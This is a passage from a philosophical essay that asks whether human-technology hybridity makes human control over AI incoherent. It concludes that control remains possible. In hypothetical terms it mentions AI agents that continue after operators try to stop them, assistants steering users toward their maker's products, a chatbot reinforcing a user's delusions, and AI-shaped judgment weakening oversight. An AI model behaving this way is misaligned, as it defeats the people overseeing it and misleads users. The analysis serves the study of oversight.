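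The parents' position changes too, because they may now have to decide whether to have this child. Refusing the scan is also a decision, and one that people around them may consider irresponsible. Even parents who want only a due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face for signs that something is wrong. In Verbeek's account, the scan can push parents in different directions. Seeing the fetus as a patient may make abortion more likely, while seeing it as a person may strengthen their attachment to it.

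The neck measurement gives only a probability. A woman who wanted certainty needed amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. Verbeek puts its risk of miscarriage at about 1 in 250, which in many cases was higher than the risk that the child had Down's syndrome. He infers that many parents implicitly cared more about ruling out Down's syndrome than about the risk of losing a healthy child. Some may instead have misunderstood the numbers or followed a doctor's advice. Either way, most had probably never compared these two outcomes before the scan gave them a reason to.

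Both the decision and the parents' role in making it come about through the scan. Without it, they would not have to decide what to do about a thick neck fold. Verbeek says that ultrasound "constitutes" them as decision-makers. He means that they have this role only in relation to the device, much as someone is a defendant only in relation to a court. He doesn't mean that the scanner is part of them, as Otto's notebook might be part of Otto.

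The ultrasound case therefore doesn't change the boundary between people and technology, but it does put their independence in doubt, because some of what the parents want can't be stated without mentioning the test. Other wants can be stated without it. Verbeek mentions parents who might refuse a scan because they believe nobody may end an unborn life, and parents who might accept one because a serious disease would affect their other children. They could have held these convictions long before the first appointment.

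It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the device itself. *fetal ultrasound as intrusion* criticizes the social and cultural practices around the scan, and explicitly not ultrasound itself. Parliament set the 24-week limit, the health system made the scans routine, and other people disapprove of those who refuse. A clinic in a country that bans abortion could use the same scanner without giving parents the same decision. Verbeek can accept this, since he holds that a technology shapes people only as part of some practice. But "the device" then means a device plus the laws, habits and professional advice around it, and people can change these without changing the machine.

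### Was there a human before the technology?

The word "mediation" suggests that humans and the world exist first and technology then comes between them. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, argues that Verbeek's account of merging does assume a human who exists before technology. *Cyborg intentionality* concludes that technology "has started to interfere explicitly with the nature of human beings" and that intentionality used to be exclusively human. If technology has always shaped how people are directed at the world, there was no exclusively human intentionality for a brain implant to change.

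Pavanini has two further objections to the idea of hybrid intentionality. The first is that Verbeek doesn't explain why an antidepressant merges with a person when a traditional herbal infusion doesn't, or what separates a modern implant from a denture or a tattoo. The second is that postphenomenologists need to distinguish the person from the device to describe how the device affects her experience, but merging is supposed to erase that distinction.

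Ihde runs into a similar problem when he suggests that we could imagine humans living without technologies in a safe and stable garden, though he accepted that every known people has had them. Pavanini replies that the inhabitants of this garden eat fish and nuts, and asks how they would catch the fish and crack the nuts. Real humans also couldn't live on raw food alone, because their bodies have evolved with cooking. Anyone who imagines them without technology is therefore no longer imagining humans.

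Pavanini's alternative, human constitutive technicity, draws on the philosophers Peter Sloterdijk and Bernard Stiegler. It holds that technology helped make humans human as they evolved. Once a group depends on chipped stones, for example, members who chip them well are more likely to survive and have children, so the tools affect which traits spread. The oldest securely dated stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, some 500,000 years older than the human genus, *Homo*.

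Verbeek had already rejected the assumption that Pavanini attributes to him. In *De grens van de mens*, he says that mediation needs a more radical reading than one on which humans and reality are fixed and technology only determines how they meet. On the more radical reading, they shape each other. He also says, citing Stiegler, that humans have always been interwoven with technology. One can also read the disputed remark about intentionality as being about a concept that philosophers used to reserve for humans.

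This defence works for mediation theory as a whole, but less well for hybrid intentionality. Verbeek describes the intentionality of someone with an implanted chip as "beyond the human", which is hard to make sense of without a prior human state to go beyond. He could drop that claim and treat implants as an especially intimate kind of mediation without giving up much else.

Both sides can also agree that a particular person exists before she uses a particular device, even if humans have never lived without technology. A woman who grew up with books and vaccines had views about parenthood before her first scan. The official in Tokyo had views about housing subsidies before her ministry gave her the application, though newspapers and spreadsheets may have helped to form them. Evidence about stone tools can show that our species didn't develop independently of technology in general, but it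 can't show how far the official's present views depend on this application.

### How much do things do?

In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), Verbeek argued that moral agency belongs to combinations of humans and technologies, and that intentionality and freedom are spread across both. One of his examples is the energy-saving light bulb. Because it was cheap to run, people began to light gardens that used to be dark, and energy use eventually rose.

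Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018), in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, think that this view attributes too much moral agency to things. They argue that when someone looks at scenery through binoculars, only the person is looking, although the binoculars affect what she sees. People could have foreseen what would happen with the light bulbs and taken precautions, but the bulbs could not. Branches in a dense forest also make a walker change direction, and an angry person may kill with a stone as well as with a gun. If shaping what people do were enough for a share in moral agency, branches and stones would have one too.

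Verbeek rejects as a misreading the idea that technologies by themselves have the agency we normally attribute to people. In a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Supernumerary Robotic Limbs. An Enactivist Approach*, he gives them "an active, though not a final, role in morality". Arzroomchilar and Novotný object that his theory leaves him no way to distinguish the human contribution from the technological one. This is slightly overstated, because Verbeek can attribute an action to a whole without treating its parts as equals, just as an orchestra can perform a symphony without its violins being musicians. But anyone who wants to correct the action needs to know what each part contributed, and Verbeek says less about that than about the whole.

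Verbeek's answer about the branches is that designers can build a *script*, Bruno Latour's term for a prescribed way of behaving, into what they make. Selinger, in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, describes one of Verbeek's favourite examples, a couch with a stitched pattern that becomes visible only as the fabric wears. The designers hoped that owners would grow attached to it and keep it longer, whereas no one arranged the forest to steer walkers. But this distinguishes the couch from the branches by what people intended, which is roughly where the critics wanted to locate agency.

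Arzroomchilar and Novotný also complain that Verbeek treats simple and sophisticated artifacts alike, such as a knife and an autonomous car. For AI, this objection matters more than the others. A sound recorder is directed at the world only in the sense that it registers some things and not others. An AI agent can also choose steps toward a goal, and may continue with them after its user has changed her mind. Verbeek's schema for composite intentionality uses an arrow to represent the technology's directedness, but the arrow is the same for a recorder and an agent, and the schema doesn't show when the technology is working against its user.

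### One device at a time

Verbeek prefers to study particular devices because he thinks earlier philosophers said too little about them. Arzroomchilar and Novotný explain that he criticises Heidegger and Karl Jaspers for looking for the origins of technology as a whole, such as a tendency to see reality as raw material, instead of examining what artifacts do in daily life. A theory that general has trouble explaining why a hearing aid and a nuclear weapon deserve different treatment.

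The opposite approach also has a drawback. According to *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, mediation theory relies mainly on case studies of how people relate to technologies at the micro-level. Pavanini adds that postphenomenologists don't define technology at all, because they hold that a thing becomes a technology through how people use it.

Verbeek still cares about the larger questions that older philosophers asked about human existence, and he faults purely empirical studies for forgetting them. His account of ultrasound extends from a screen in a clinic to a society's idea of responsible parenthood, but he gets there by following one device and the people around it. Some effects become visible only when many people use the same system. If the Japanese government's application made every official's draft answer slightly more cautious, each official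 might reasonably think her own was fine, while the government as a whole became less willing to tell parliament anything.

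## What did Haraway's cyborg say about control?

Haraway works at the large scale that Verbeek's case studies mostly leave out. *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 2016), first published in *Socialist Review* in 1985, treats weapons, factories, hospitals and families as parts of one world system. She defines a cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism that belongs to both social reality and fiction. The idea began in space research. According to Coyne's *The "intellectual cyborg"*, NASA scientists thought human bodies would need mechanical and chemical supplements to exist beyond the Earth.

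Haraway made the cyborg an "ironic political myth" for socialist feminists. She thought that most American socialists and feminists saw high technology mainly as domination and opposed it in the name of a natural, organic body. She uses irony to mean holding on to incompatible ideas because both are true, so her sentences don't always work as premises the way Clark's do.

### Three broken boundaries

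Haraway says that three boundaries had broken down in American scientific culture by the late twentieth century. One was the boundary between humans and animals. People had tried to base it on language, tool use, social behaviour and mental events, but she thinks none of these convincingly separates humans from animals.

Haraway also questions the boundary between organisms and machines. Older machines didn't move or design themselves, and anyone who thought otherwise seemed paranoid. By the 1980s, Haraway was less sure: "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." Biologists had begun to describe organisms as information-processing devices, in much the same terms that engineers used for telephone networks and weapons. A shared vocabulary is fairly weak evidence of a shared nature, since the same equations might describe things as different as traffic and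 blood flow. But Haraway thinks that people redesign bodies and jobs to fit such descriptions.

Haraway treats the boundary between the physical and the non-physical as part of the boundary between organisms and machines. Microelectronic devices are everywhere and nearly invisible, and they work by signals. She warns that small machines, such as cruise missiles, can be very dangerous. She also writes that people are "nowhere near so fluid" as signals. For example, a company can move an order from Detroit to Singapore in seconds, but a laid-off worker with a mortgage in Detroit can't move as quickly.

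Haraway describes her essay as an argument for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries and for responsibility in their construction". The pleasure includes that of being skilled with machines, which she says women previously needed excuses to enjoy. People draw these boundaries, so they have to answer for where they put them. Japan draws one by letting AI draft answers but requiring officials to judge them, and Ireland draws a stricter one. Haraway's argument is compatible with both, but she denies that governments can find the right line in nature.

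### A claim with a date

Haraway writes that "by the late twentieth century, our time, a mythic time", we are all cyborgs. She compares the change to the rise of industrial capitalism and traces many of its scientific ideas to the period since the Second World War. Coyne's summary, that we are all *now* cyborgs, is therefore more accurate than the common one, which groups her with Clark and Verbeek as holding that humans have always been cyborgs. The common summary is roughly right about Clark, who makes a claim about human nature, but wrong about Haraway.

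Haraway's one claim about the more distant past is that humans did not begin in a state of natural wholeness and later fall out of it. She thinks the new technologies expose the older social categories as unnatural too. This does not mean that earlier people were cyborgs, because although a medieval peasant depended on his plough and his lord, nobody managed his body as a communications system.

A closer connection with AI can look like nothing new if technology has always been part of people. But if particular armies, companies and laboratories created the cyborg within living memory, we can ask what they wanted from it and whether other arrangements are possible. Haraway thinks people can change their present condition, though they can't return to an earlier one.

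### The offspring of command and control

The "cyb" in "cyborg" comes from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Hayles (1999) explains in *How We Became Posthuman* that cybernetics takes its name from the Greek for "steersman", and that its founders wanted a single theory of communication and control for animals, humans and machines. Haraway finds the same ambition in C3I, the military abbreviation for command, control, communication and intelligence, which accounted for $84 billion of the 1984 American defence budget.

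In Haraway's account, engineers and biologists had translated the world into problems of coding. They sought a common language "in which all resistance to instrumental control disappears". Someone who exercises this kind of control pays less attention to whole things than to what flows between them, and at what rate. For example, she expected planners to discuss childbirth in terms of population control and individual decision-makers who maximise their goals. Verbeek describes parents who become decision-makers through an ultrasound scan, which fits this prediction quite well.

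Haraway calls the resulting system the "informatics of domination". Her chart of it shows changes from "comfortable old hierarchical dominations" to "scary new networks", in which robotics replaces labour and artificial intelligence replaces mind. Her main economic example is what Richard Gordon called the homework economy, in which more and more people, including men, work on the insecure terms that employers once reserved for women. Electronics companies recruited young Korean women from high schools and valued them partly because they could read English. Haraway insists that new technology made this economy possible but didn't cause it, because the system depends on relations among people. Her informatics of domination therefore needs no machine with goals of its own, only companies and armies that use machines to direct distant, scattered people.

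She also denies that the cyborg's military origin settles what it will become. She writes that cyborgs are the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and that such offspring are often unfaithful to their parents. She offers her own life as evidence. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States spent heavily on science education, which enabled her, "an Irish Catholic girl", to earn a PhD in biology. The policy was meant to produce loyal technocrats, but it also produced many dissidents. She gives feminist writers the task of recoding communication and intelligence to subvert command and control, the other two parts of C3I.

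### Which humans?

Haraway argues that Western thought has long used pairs such as self and other, maker and made, and agent and resource to justify the domination of women, people of colour, workers, animals and nature. The self in these pairs is "the One who is not dominated", and it seems autonomous because others serve it. A plantation owner could think of himself as independent only because enslaved people grew his food. For Haraway, a claim about control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who controls whom.

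The phrase "human control over AI" leaves this out. Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI system to set its workers' shifts and pace, and the managers can correct or stop the system whenever they like. Humans then have full control of it in the narrow sense. But a packer who can't correct or stop the system follows its instructions all day. In the wide sense of control, the managers may reach their goals partly by preventing her from reaching hers. None of the official definitions of loss of control would cover this case, since the system does what some humans want.

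In *Re-thinking "Human-centric" AI*, Biswas Mellamphy (2021) applies a similar criticism to the demand that AI be human-centred. Drawing on the philosopher Val Plumwood, Biswas Mellamphy argues that the idea that humans should command everything else follows a "master model". Aristotle, for example, defended slavery by likening the master's rule over the slave to the mind's rule over the body and to human rule over animals. People who see this model as simply human overlook the people it excluded.

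The history makes it worth asking who will give the commands, but it is a poor reason to give up the ability to stop a machine. A passenger can want a train to have working brakes without sharing Aristotle's view of slaves or believing that humans are superior. Biswas Mellamphy concedes that critical posthumanism, which the article recommends as an alternative to human mastery, doesn't mean giving up human oversight altogether.

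Haraway also asks who counts as "us" in her own writing. Her answer relies on the theorist Chela Sandoval, who argued that "women of color" in the United States shared no essential feature. They had formed a group by deliberate coalition, after others had left them out of both "women" and "blacks". Haraway's local example is the Livermore Action Group, which campaigned against nuclear weapons research and held together witches, engineers, Christians and Leninists. If she is right, a group can act together and set goals without a natural unity. "Humanity" could then also be a principal, but only to the extent that people had built the coalition.

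### Hayles and the self that owns itself

Hayles, an American literary scholar who also trained in chemistry, criticises an idea of the person that she calls the liberal humanist subject. She takes her description of it from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who found it in the work of Thomas Hobbes and John Locke. This individual owns his person and capacities and owes society nothing for them. Freedom, on this view, is independence from the wills of others, and it depends on self-ownership. Hobbes and Locke placed this individual in a state of nature that existed before markets. Macpherson argued that they had based their picture of nature on a market society, so the self-owning individual was a product of the society he was supposed to explain.

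The idea also never described most people. Hayles says it applied at best to those with "the wealth, power, and leisure" to see themselves as autonomous (quoted in Goodreads' *How We Became Posthuman Quotes*).

Hayles argues that a newer idea of the person, the posthuman, is replacing the older one. It treats a person as a collection of different parts, with changing boundaries, who can be joined to intelligent machines. Someone can be posthuman without any implant, and Hayles concludes, unlike Haraway, that "we have always been posthuman". But she doesn't welcome every version of the idea. Her nightmare is that people might come to treat their bodies as fashion accessories, and she wants a posthuman who accepts having a body and being mortal.

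Hayles writes that for the posthuman there is "no a priori way to identify a self-will" that is clearly distinct from someone else's will. This threatens the assumption that people's goals are independent of the AI they use. But "a priori" means only that we can't draw the line in advance, by reasoning alone. We may still be able to draw it in a particular case. For example, a woman who has come to want a certain investment may learn that her adviser earned a commission for recommending it, and reconsider.

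Hayles also attacks the belief that conscious will masters its surroundings. In a passage quoted in Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy*, she says that "the very illusion of control bespeaks a fundamental ignorance" of how consciousness, organism and environment come about. Her best example comes from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a navy vessel. When the steering system failed, the navigators had to work out the ship's position with charts and pocket calculators. As a group, they settled into a workable method before any of them understood it.

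This shows that people can solve a problem without anyone consciously designing the solution, but not that the crew had no control, since they wanted to know where the ship was and found out. Hayles has a strong case against control as mastery, in which a conscious mind stands outside a system and directs it, but a much weaker one against control as the ability to set goals and reach them. She herself said in 1999 that agency and choice deserved serious thought in a posthuman setting.

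Hayles (2025), in *Bacteria to AI*, again calls for rethinking agency, decision-making and control. In an interview with Damiani (2025), *When We Became Posthuman*, she says that people and AI systems already work together in "cognitive assemblages", and that it is a disastrous mistake to think only humans have agency in them. She finds it unclear whether free will operates there. But she keeps some boundaries around the individual. Microbes in the body influence people's decisions, she says, but when Tolstoy's Anna Karenina throws herself in front of a train, her microbes die with her, so she must have made that decision as an individual.

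The example shows that closely connected beings can have opposed interests, as a person and an AI assistant do when the assistant steers her toward its maker's products. It doesn't prove that the microbes had no influence.

### Illusory mastery and real domination

Even if mastery was always an illusion, it doesn't follow that nobody has any control to lose, or that there is no real difference between people who are dominated and people who aren't. The plantation owner was wrong to think himself independent, since he depended on the people he enslaved, but he could still sell them, a power they did not have over him.

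Haraway's politics requires this difference. "Some differences are playful; some are poles of world historical systems of domination," she writes, and she wants people to know which are which. She considers who controls the interpretation of the body's boundaries in medicine a major feminist issue, and she refers to women's "unrealized, potential control" over reproduction. She thinks women should have more of this kind of control. Hayles reminds Damiani that wage labourers were better off than serfs, and asks how to keep what was valuable in liberal humanism. She also cites Lisa Lowe's argument that the leisure of middle-class English people depended on the servitude of others on plantations. Lowe's argument makes the history of freedom less flattering, but it also relies on the difference between free and enslaved people.

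A harder problem is that domination seems to require overriding someone's will, and a young woman whose school trained her for the assembly line may want much of what the company wants. Haraway would say that she can resist even if others have always shaped who she is. The Chicana poet Cherríe Moraga expressed an identity of her own in a mixture of English and Spanish, both conquerors' languages. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only an untouched self can be free, but it doesn't tell us how to distinguish resistance from compliance in a doubtful case. Haraway gives examples but no test, and she warns against sorting people into the clear-sighted and the manipulated.

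Near the end of the essay she writes that "the machine is us", and that machines "do not dominate or threaten us". This fits the missile and the assembly line, which some people use against others. It is less convincing for an AI system that keeps pursuing a goal after its operators try to stop it. Coyne looked for updates from Haraway on the cyborg in light of conversational AI and found nothing direct. But Haraway's question about who dominates whom also applies to that kind of AI system, and the warehouse managers might then be in the same position as the packer.

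## Does hybridity mean there is no separate human to control AI?

Someone who accepts what Clark, Verbeek or Haraway says about humans and technology might go on to reject the idea of human control over AI. The argument would run like this:

1. Technology is part of what makes humans what they are.
2. AI is one of the technologies that do this.
3. Only something distinct from an AI system can control it.
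4. Humans therefore can't control AI, because they are not distinct from it.

If this is right, "human control over AI" has no proper subject, because there is no separate human to do the controlling. This is more radical than the familiar claim that AI will be hard to control, which still leaves engineers a problem they can work on.

Even if AI helps to make people what they are, they could remain distinct from it, so the argument is incomplete. Sputnik helped to make Haraway a biologist without becoming part of her, and the parents in Verbeek's example remain separate from the ultrasound scanner that helps to shape them. Clark's view supports the argument better, because a mind that includes a notebook isn't wholly distinct from the notebook. The argument therefore works only if AI is part of people in Clark's sense, and few AI systems meet his conditions.

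### Who argues something like this?

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) come closest to answering yes in *Position: AI as Part of Self*. They say that worries about controlling AI assume human thinking is separate from artificial systems, and that this assumption becomes harder to defend as AI systems direct people's attention, frame their choices and take part in their reasoning. In their view, safety then has to come from co-regulation, in which the human and the AI continually adjust to each other as parts of one system, rather than from constraining the AI from outside.

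Gutoreva and colleagues support this with the work of the biologist Michael Levin, who thinks that the boundary of a self depends on the region in which an organism takes measurements and acts, not on its anatomy. On his view, the boundary can expand when the organism joins with other systems. They infer that sustained use of AI really expands the self. But a microscope also extends the region in which a biologist takes measurements, and most people would want a further reason before calling it part of her.

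They don't conclude that there is nobody to control AI. They think co-regulation makes the control problem "tractable", which it could hardly be without someone to do the controlling.

Jones (2018) makes a related argument about autonomous weapons in *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which uses feminist posthuman theory to criticise how people debating these weapons conceive of the relation between human and machine. A discussion of Jones's later book, on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that people who imagine humans and machines as "separate and separable" overlook the life-and-death decisions that the two already make together. For example, an officer may approve a strike on a target that software picked out. Hälterlein and Weber go further in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, holding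 that feminist studies of science and technology have refuted the idea that meaningful human control over such weapons can secure human autonomy.

These arguments can support more regulation as easily as less. A treaty covering only weapons that fire by themselves would miss the software that chose the officer's target. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Jones's insights are meant to correct this kind of mistake and make regulation effective. That is a reason to extend control to the whole process of choosing targets.

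Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec object to control for a different reason. Chin and colleagues quote them as wanting to move "from control to coordination, from influence to resonance". Watson and Brezovec draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described social systems as *autopoietic*, meaning that they produce and maintain themselves. In their view, outsiders can disturb such a system but can't command it, and the system's own workings determine what happens next. If a government caps rents, for instance, landlords may sell their flats. Watson and Brezovec therefore recommend "attunement", or intervening in ways that fit how a system already works.

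Watson (2025), in *Observing the Environment of Technology*, describes technology as a closed system that refers to itself and sustains its own structures, although it does so in feedback with people. If such a system escapes control, it does so because it is too separate from the people who want to control it. This is almost the opposite of the argument from hybridity, in which technology is not separate enough from people for them to control it. Watson also keeps humans and machines distinct. The University of Cambridge quotes Watson as predicting that the boundary between them will become less clear "even though their distinctiveness will remain".

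Chin and colleagues reply that attunement closely resembles what they call control. A government that wants more heat pumps can subsidise them instead of installing them itself, and if it reliably gets the number it wanted, it has steered the market. Even someone who wouldn't call this control needs a word for the difference between a government that can do it and one that can't.

In his essay *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward A. Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that we are not, because "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have". The essay appeared in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Prem and colleagues, 2022), a collection that Lee co-edited.

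Lee attacks what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology results from deliberate, top-down design. He instead compares technology to fishing boats in Brittany, an example from the French philosopher Alain. Boatbuilders copy only the boats that come back, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Software engineers likewise produce variations, which are shaped more by their programming languages and libraries than by their own decisions, and the surrounding culture largely determines which variations survive. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. Facebook also changes its users, so people and technology evolve together.

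Coevolution doesn't merge the things that coevolve. Bees and flowers shaped each other over millions of years and are still separate organisms. Lee's claim is also about the development of technology as a whole, so it can be true even if an engineer can switch off a particular model. He briefly wonders whether people can still turn the technology off, but he doesn't argue that they can't.

He also doesn't think people are powerless. He says they can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. If nudging reliably produces the outcome people intend, they have control in the wide sense. If it only helps a little, they still have some influence, which they could lose. *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024) asks to what extent humans control the development of technology, which is a more useful question than whether they control it at all.

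Lee is pessimistic about laws that restrict what companies build. He says that privacy laws have mostly produced pop-ups that people click away, and that outlawing specific technologies won't work. This is too general, because from 1987 governments restricted and then largely phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. AI may be harder to restrict than those chemicals, but that would be because of particular features of AI, not because technology evolves.

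### From technology in general to one AI system

Even if humans have always been partly technological, a fraud detector that a bank installed last week need not be part of the clerk who reads its warnings. Similarly, every human community has a language, and language plausibly helps to make people what they are, but it doesn't follow that Finnish is part of what makes a Peruvian farmer who she is.

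The premise that AI helps to make humans what they are is therefore true of, at most, some systems and some people. It fits a personal assistant with a memory fairly well and a runaway model very badly, so the argument is weakest for the systems that people most fear losing control of. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They say that they treat AI as a fairly unified category, and that claims they developed mainly for conversational language models may not hold for agents that work over long periods.

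The controller also doesn't have to be the user. Even if the assistant really has become part of a woman's mind, it hasn't become part of the engineer who maintains it, or of a judge who can order the company to change it. They can still direct, correct and stop it, although stopping it might be more like operating on her than repairing a machine. This may give them a strong moral reason to hesitate, or to ask for her consent first, but it doesn't make control impossible.

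A defender of the argument could reply that the engineer and the judge also have assistants, perhaps built on the same model. Her stored memories still wouldn't be part of either of them. But all three people might have picked up similar habits of thought from their assistants, which could make the engineer and the judge worse at noticing what has gone wrong with her assistant.

### Distinct without a sharp boundary

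Two things can be distinct even when the boundary between them is vague. Nobody can say exactly where the river Elbe ends and the North Sea begins, but a ship in the port of Hamburg is clearly in the river. Similarly, the official in Tokyo may be unable to say which ideas in a finished answer were hers and which came from the application, but her ministry can still distinguish her from the application when it decides whom to promote or which software to delete.

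The phrase "separate and separable" combines two ideas, but things can be separate without being separable. A person's heart and lungs can't be separated for long, since each fails without the other, but they are distinct organs and a surgeon can repair one of them. Similarly, someone might depend on an AI system so heavily that she couldn't work without it. She would be in a weak position to bargain with the company that runs it, but she and the system would still be separate.

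Levin's account of the self doesn't remove the distinction either, since it describes every living system as maintaining a boundary, though one that can move. Gutoreva and colleagues add that people in cultures with a more collective idea of the self may draw the line between self and AI somewhere else. If so, anyone giving an account of control has to say where they draw the line and why.

Their own proposal for measuring how closely a human and an AI system are joined shows how hard it is to do without the distinction. They suggest using mutual information, a quantity from information theory that measures how much one sequence of events tells us about another:

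I(H; A) = Σ p(h, a) log₂ [ p(h, a) / (p(h) p(a)) ]

Here h is what the human decides, a is what the AI system recommends, and p(h, a) is how often the two occur together. The sum runs over all combinations. Suppose a system recommends granting half of all housing claims and refusing the rest. If an official's decisions are independent of the recommendations, the mutual information is 0. If she agrees with 90% of the recommendations to grant and 90% of those to refuse, it is about 0.53 bits per decision, and if she always agrees, it is 1 bit. Even then, a researcher needs separate records of the system's recommendations and the official's decisions, so measuring how tightly the official and the system are coupled requires telling them apart first.

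The formula is also symmetrical in H and A, so the result doesn't show whether the human or the AI is leading. She may be copying the system, the system may have learned from her past decisions, or the claims may be so clear that any competent person would decide them the same way. Her control over the outcome is very different in these cases, although the measured coupling is the same. Gutoreva and colleagues also propose measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which comes closer to measuring control. But an official who diverged at random would score well on this measure without controlling anything.

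### Controllers inside the systems they control

A thermostat is part of the heating system it controls, and it can regulate the room's temperature only because the room changes its reading. Feedback always involves influence in both directions, so being influenced by something doesn't by itself prevent anyone from controlling it. People also control themselves, at least some of the time, without being distinct from themselves.

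The premise that only something distinct from an AI system can control it is therefore false if "distinct" means sharing no parts with the system or being free of its influence. The premise is more plausible if it means that something has to act as a controller, for example by comparing what happens with a goal and correcting the difference. But a hybrid can contain its own controller in that sense.

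*Cognition spaces* (2026) allows for this possibility. It describes "integrated" hybrids, such as people with brain-computer interfaces or people tightly coupled to a language model, which have a lasting internal structure and do more than cooperate on a task. The human can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the whole system does if the hybrid is well regulated, but in poorly regulated hybrids feedback amplifies errors, dependence or delusions. The paper classifies these hybrids without estimating how common each kind is, but it implies that close integration doesn't determine how much control the human has. For example, a man whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged every night for a year may be as closely tied to it as a patient is to a well-adjusted implant.

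Some kinds of influence do ruin control. A thermostat directly above a radiator switches the heating off while the rest of the room is still cold. Every thermostat is connected to the heating, but this one fails because the radiator distorts the reading it depends on. AI may similarly distort the judgment of the people who supervise it.

### Checking AI with judgment that AI has shaped

Lee points toward this problem when he doubts that putting a human in the loop would make autonomous weapons safer. If AI systems are very good at influencing decisions, the human who has to approve a strike may approve whatever the machine recommends. Gutoreva and colleagues give a fuller version of the argument, without assuming that AI is literally part of anyone's mind. Their version is the best argument in this area, and its claim about AI's effect on human judgment can replace the claim that humans are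 not distinct from AI.

Gutoreva and colleagues argue against an influential approach to automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who in 2000 proposed a way of deciding how much of a task to automate. By their account, this approach protects human supervision through suitable levels of automation and well-calibrated trust. It also assumes that a supervisor who has lost control of a process can regain it. For example, a pilot who has relied too much on the autopilot can switch it off and fly the plane herself.

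Gutoreva and colleagues think that modern AI agents violate this assumption and that good design can't fix the problem. One reason is that agents carry out long tasks in many steps and can disrupt supervision before anyone restores it. The other is that agents begin to change the thinking their supervisors were supposed to use to check them.

Only the point about changed thinking concerns hybridity. An agent that acts too quickly or for too long would be just as hard to supervise for someone whose thinking had never been affected by technology. The two reasons also tend to apply to different systems. A chatbot that someone consults all day has more opportunity to change how she thinks than an agent that works overnight in a data centre. So the reply to Parasuraman and colleagues depends heavily on agents, and Gutoreva and colleagues admit that their claims may not extend to some systems,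 including agents.

Still, the two can come together. Suppose the Tokyo official supervises an agent that drafts 100 answers a week, 10 of which contain a serious error. At first she approves all the sound drafts and catches 8 of the 10 errors, so about 2% of the 92 drafts she approves are faulty. After a year of reading the agent's drafts and asking a chatbot to explain them, she has come to share the agent's blind spots and catches only 2 errors. Now about 8% of the 98 drafts she approves are faulty, compared with 10% if nobody checked them. Her minister might notice that she sends back fewer drafts and conclude that the agent has improved.

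She could also ask a second AI tool to check the drafts. If she and the tool each miss 2 of the 10 errors, and miss them independently, an average of 0.4 errors a week gets past both. If they miss the same 2, the tool catches none of the errors she missed. She may not easily be able to tell which is happening, particularly if the tool comes from the same company as the agent or helped form her idea of what an error looks like.

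These numbers are invented, but the studies of clinicians and data labellers that Bengio and colleagues describe give some reason to expect the pattern. Gutoreva and colleagues cite older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations too readily, especially under time pressure. They also fear that people who ask an AI system for explanations still feel they understand but lose the ability to audit what they read. A chatbot gives them one fluent answer, whereas a search engine used to show them several sources that might disagree.

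The more ambitious part of their case has less support. They borrow the idea of "System 0", AI processing that filters what people encounter before they begin to think about it, and claim that ordinary oversight can't cover this filtering. They acknowledge that System 0 is a theoretical proposal that has not been directly tested, and that their own framework has not been directly validated either. They also concede that AI may shape people's thinking continuously only under certain conditions, such as long use.

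How often the official relies on the agent is a poor measure of how well she supervises it. Gutoreva and colleagues draw on decision theory to distinguish relying on AI too much or too little overall from relying on it in the wrong cases. If the agent outperforms her on 70 drafts out of 100, she might accept exactly 70 and still include some that she would have written better herself. Requiring officials to rewrite 30% of drafts would then make her look independent without helping her find the errors.

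None of this makes control incoherent. To describe the official's decline, we have to distinguish the agent's errors from her failure to notice them, and assume that a wrong subsidy figure is wrong even if she and the agent both accept it. Her ministry could measure her decline by secretly planting errors in the drafts, or by comparing her with colleagues who have never used the agent. If she did badly, the ministry would know that she had lost much of her control over the quality of the answers. She would still have control in the narrow sense that she could stop the agent, but she would be less likely to know when to stop it.

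If everyone learned to think with the help of similar AI systems, no such colleagues would be left, and the people who planted the errors and interpreted the results would have AI-shaped judgment too. They could still supervise AI if their checks didn't fail in the same places as the system they were checking. Scientists have always had to check instruments with other instruments. They find faults because instruments that work in different ways disagree, and because a bad measurement eventually leads to a bridge that doesn't fit. But if a few similar models came to shape nearly everyone's judgment, checks with different weaknesses would become scarce, and control could become very hard to keep.

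Gutoreva and colleagues rely on human control more than their thesis suggests. They want AI to support people's reasoning while "preserving human oversight", and they hope that co-regulation will maintain "active human control". In the joint system they describe, humans remain responsible for setting goals and making value judgments. They also say that human sovereignty now depends on actively preserving cognitive boundaries. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that external control is the wrong place to look for alignment, unless they mean only that such control isn't enough.

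That more modest reading is probably the best one, since they reject the external control of either party *alone*. But they also write that recommendation systems already help construct people's intentions. If so, having humans set the goals doesn't guarantee that the goals are independent of AI. A family that receives too little money because of a wrong subsidy figure will eventually complain. But if years of drafts slowly changed what both officials and families regarded as a fair subsidy, perhaps nobody would complain.

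## Can a person who is partly constituted by technology be in control?

A controller needn't be wholly distinct from what it controls, but it doesn't follow that a person with technology in her mind or body controls anything. That depends on what control requires. Chin and colleagues give a detailed account of this, which starts from what people want to achieve rather than from the machines they want to restrain. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest.

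### Setting goals and reaching them

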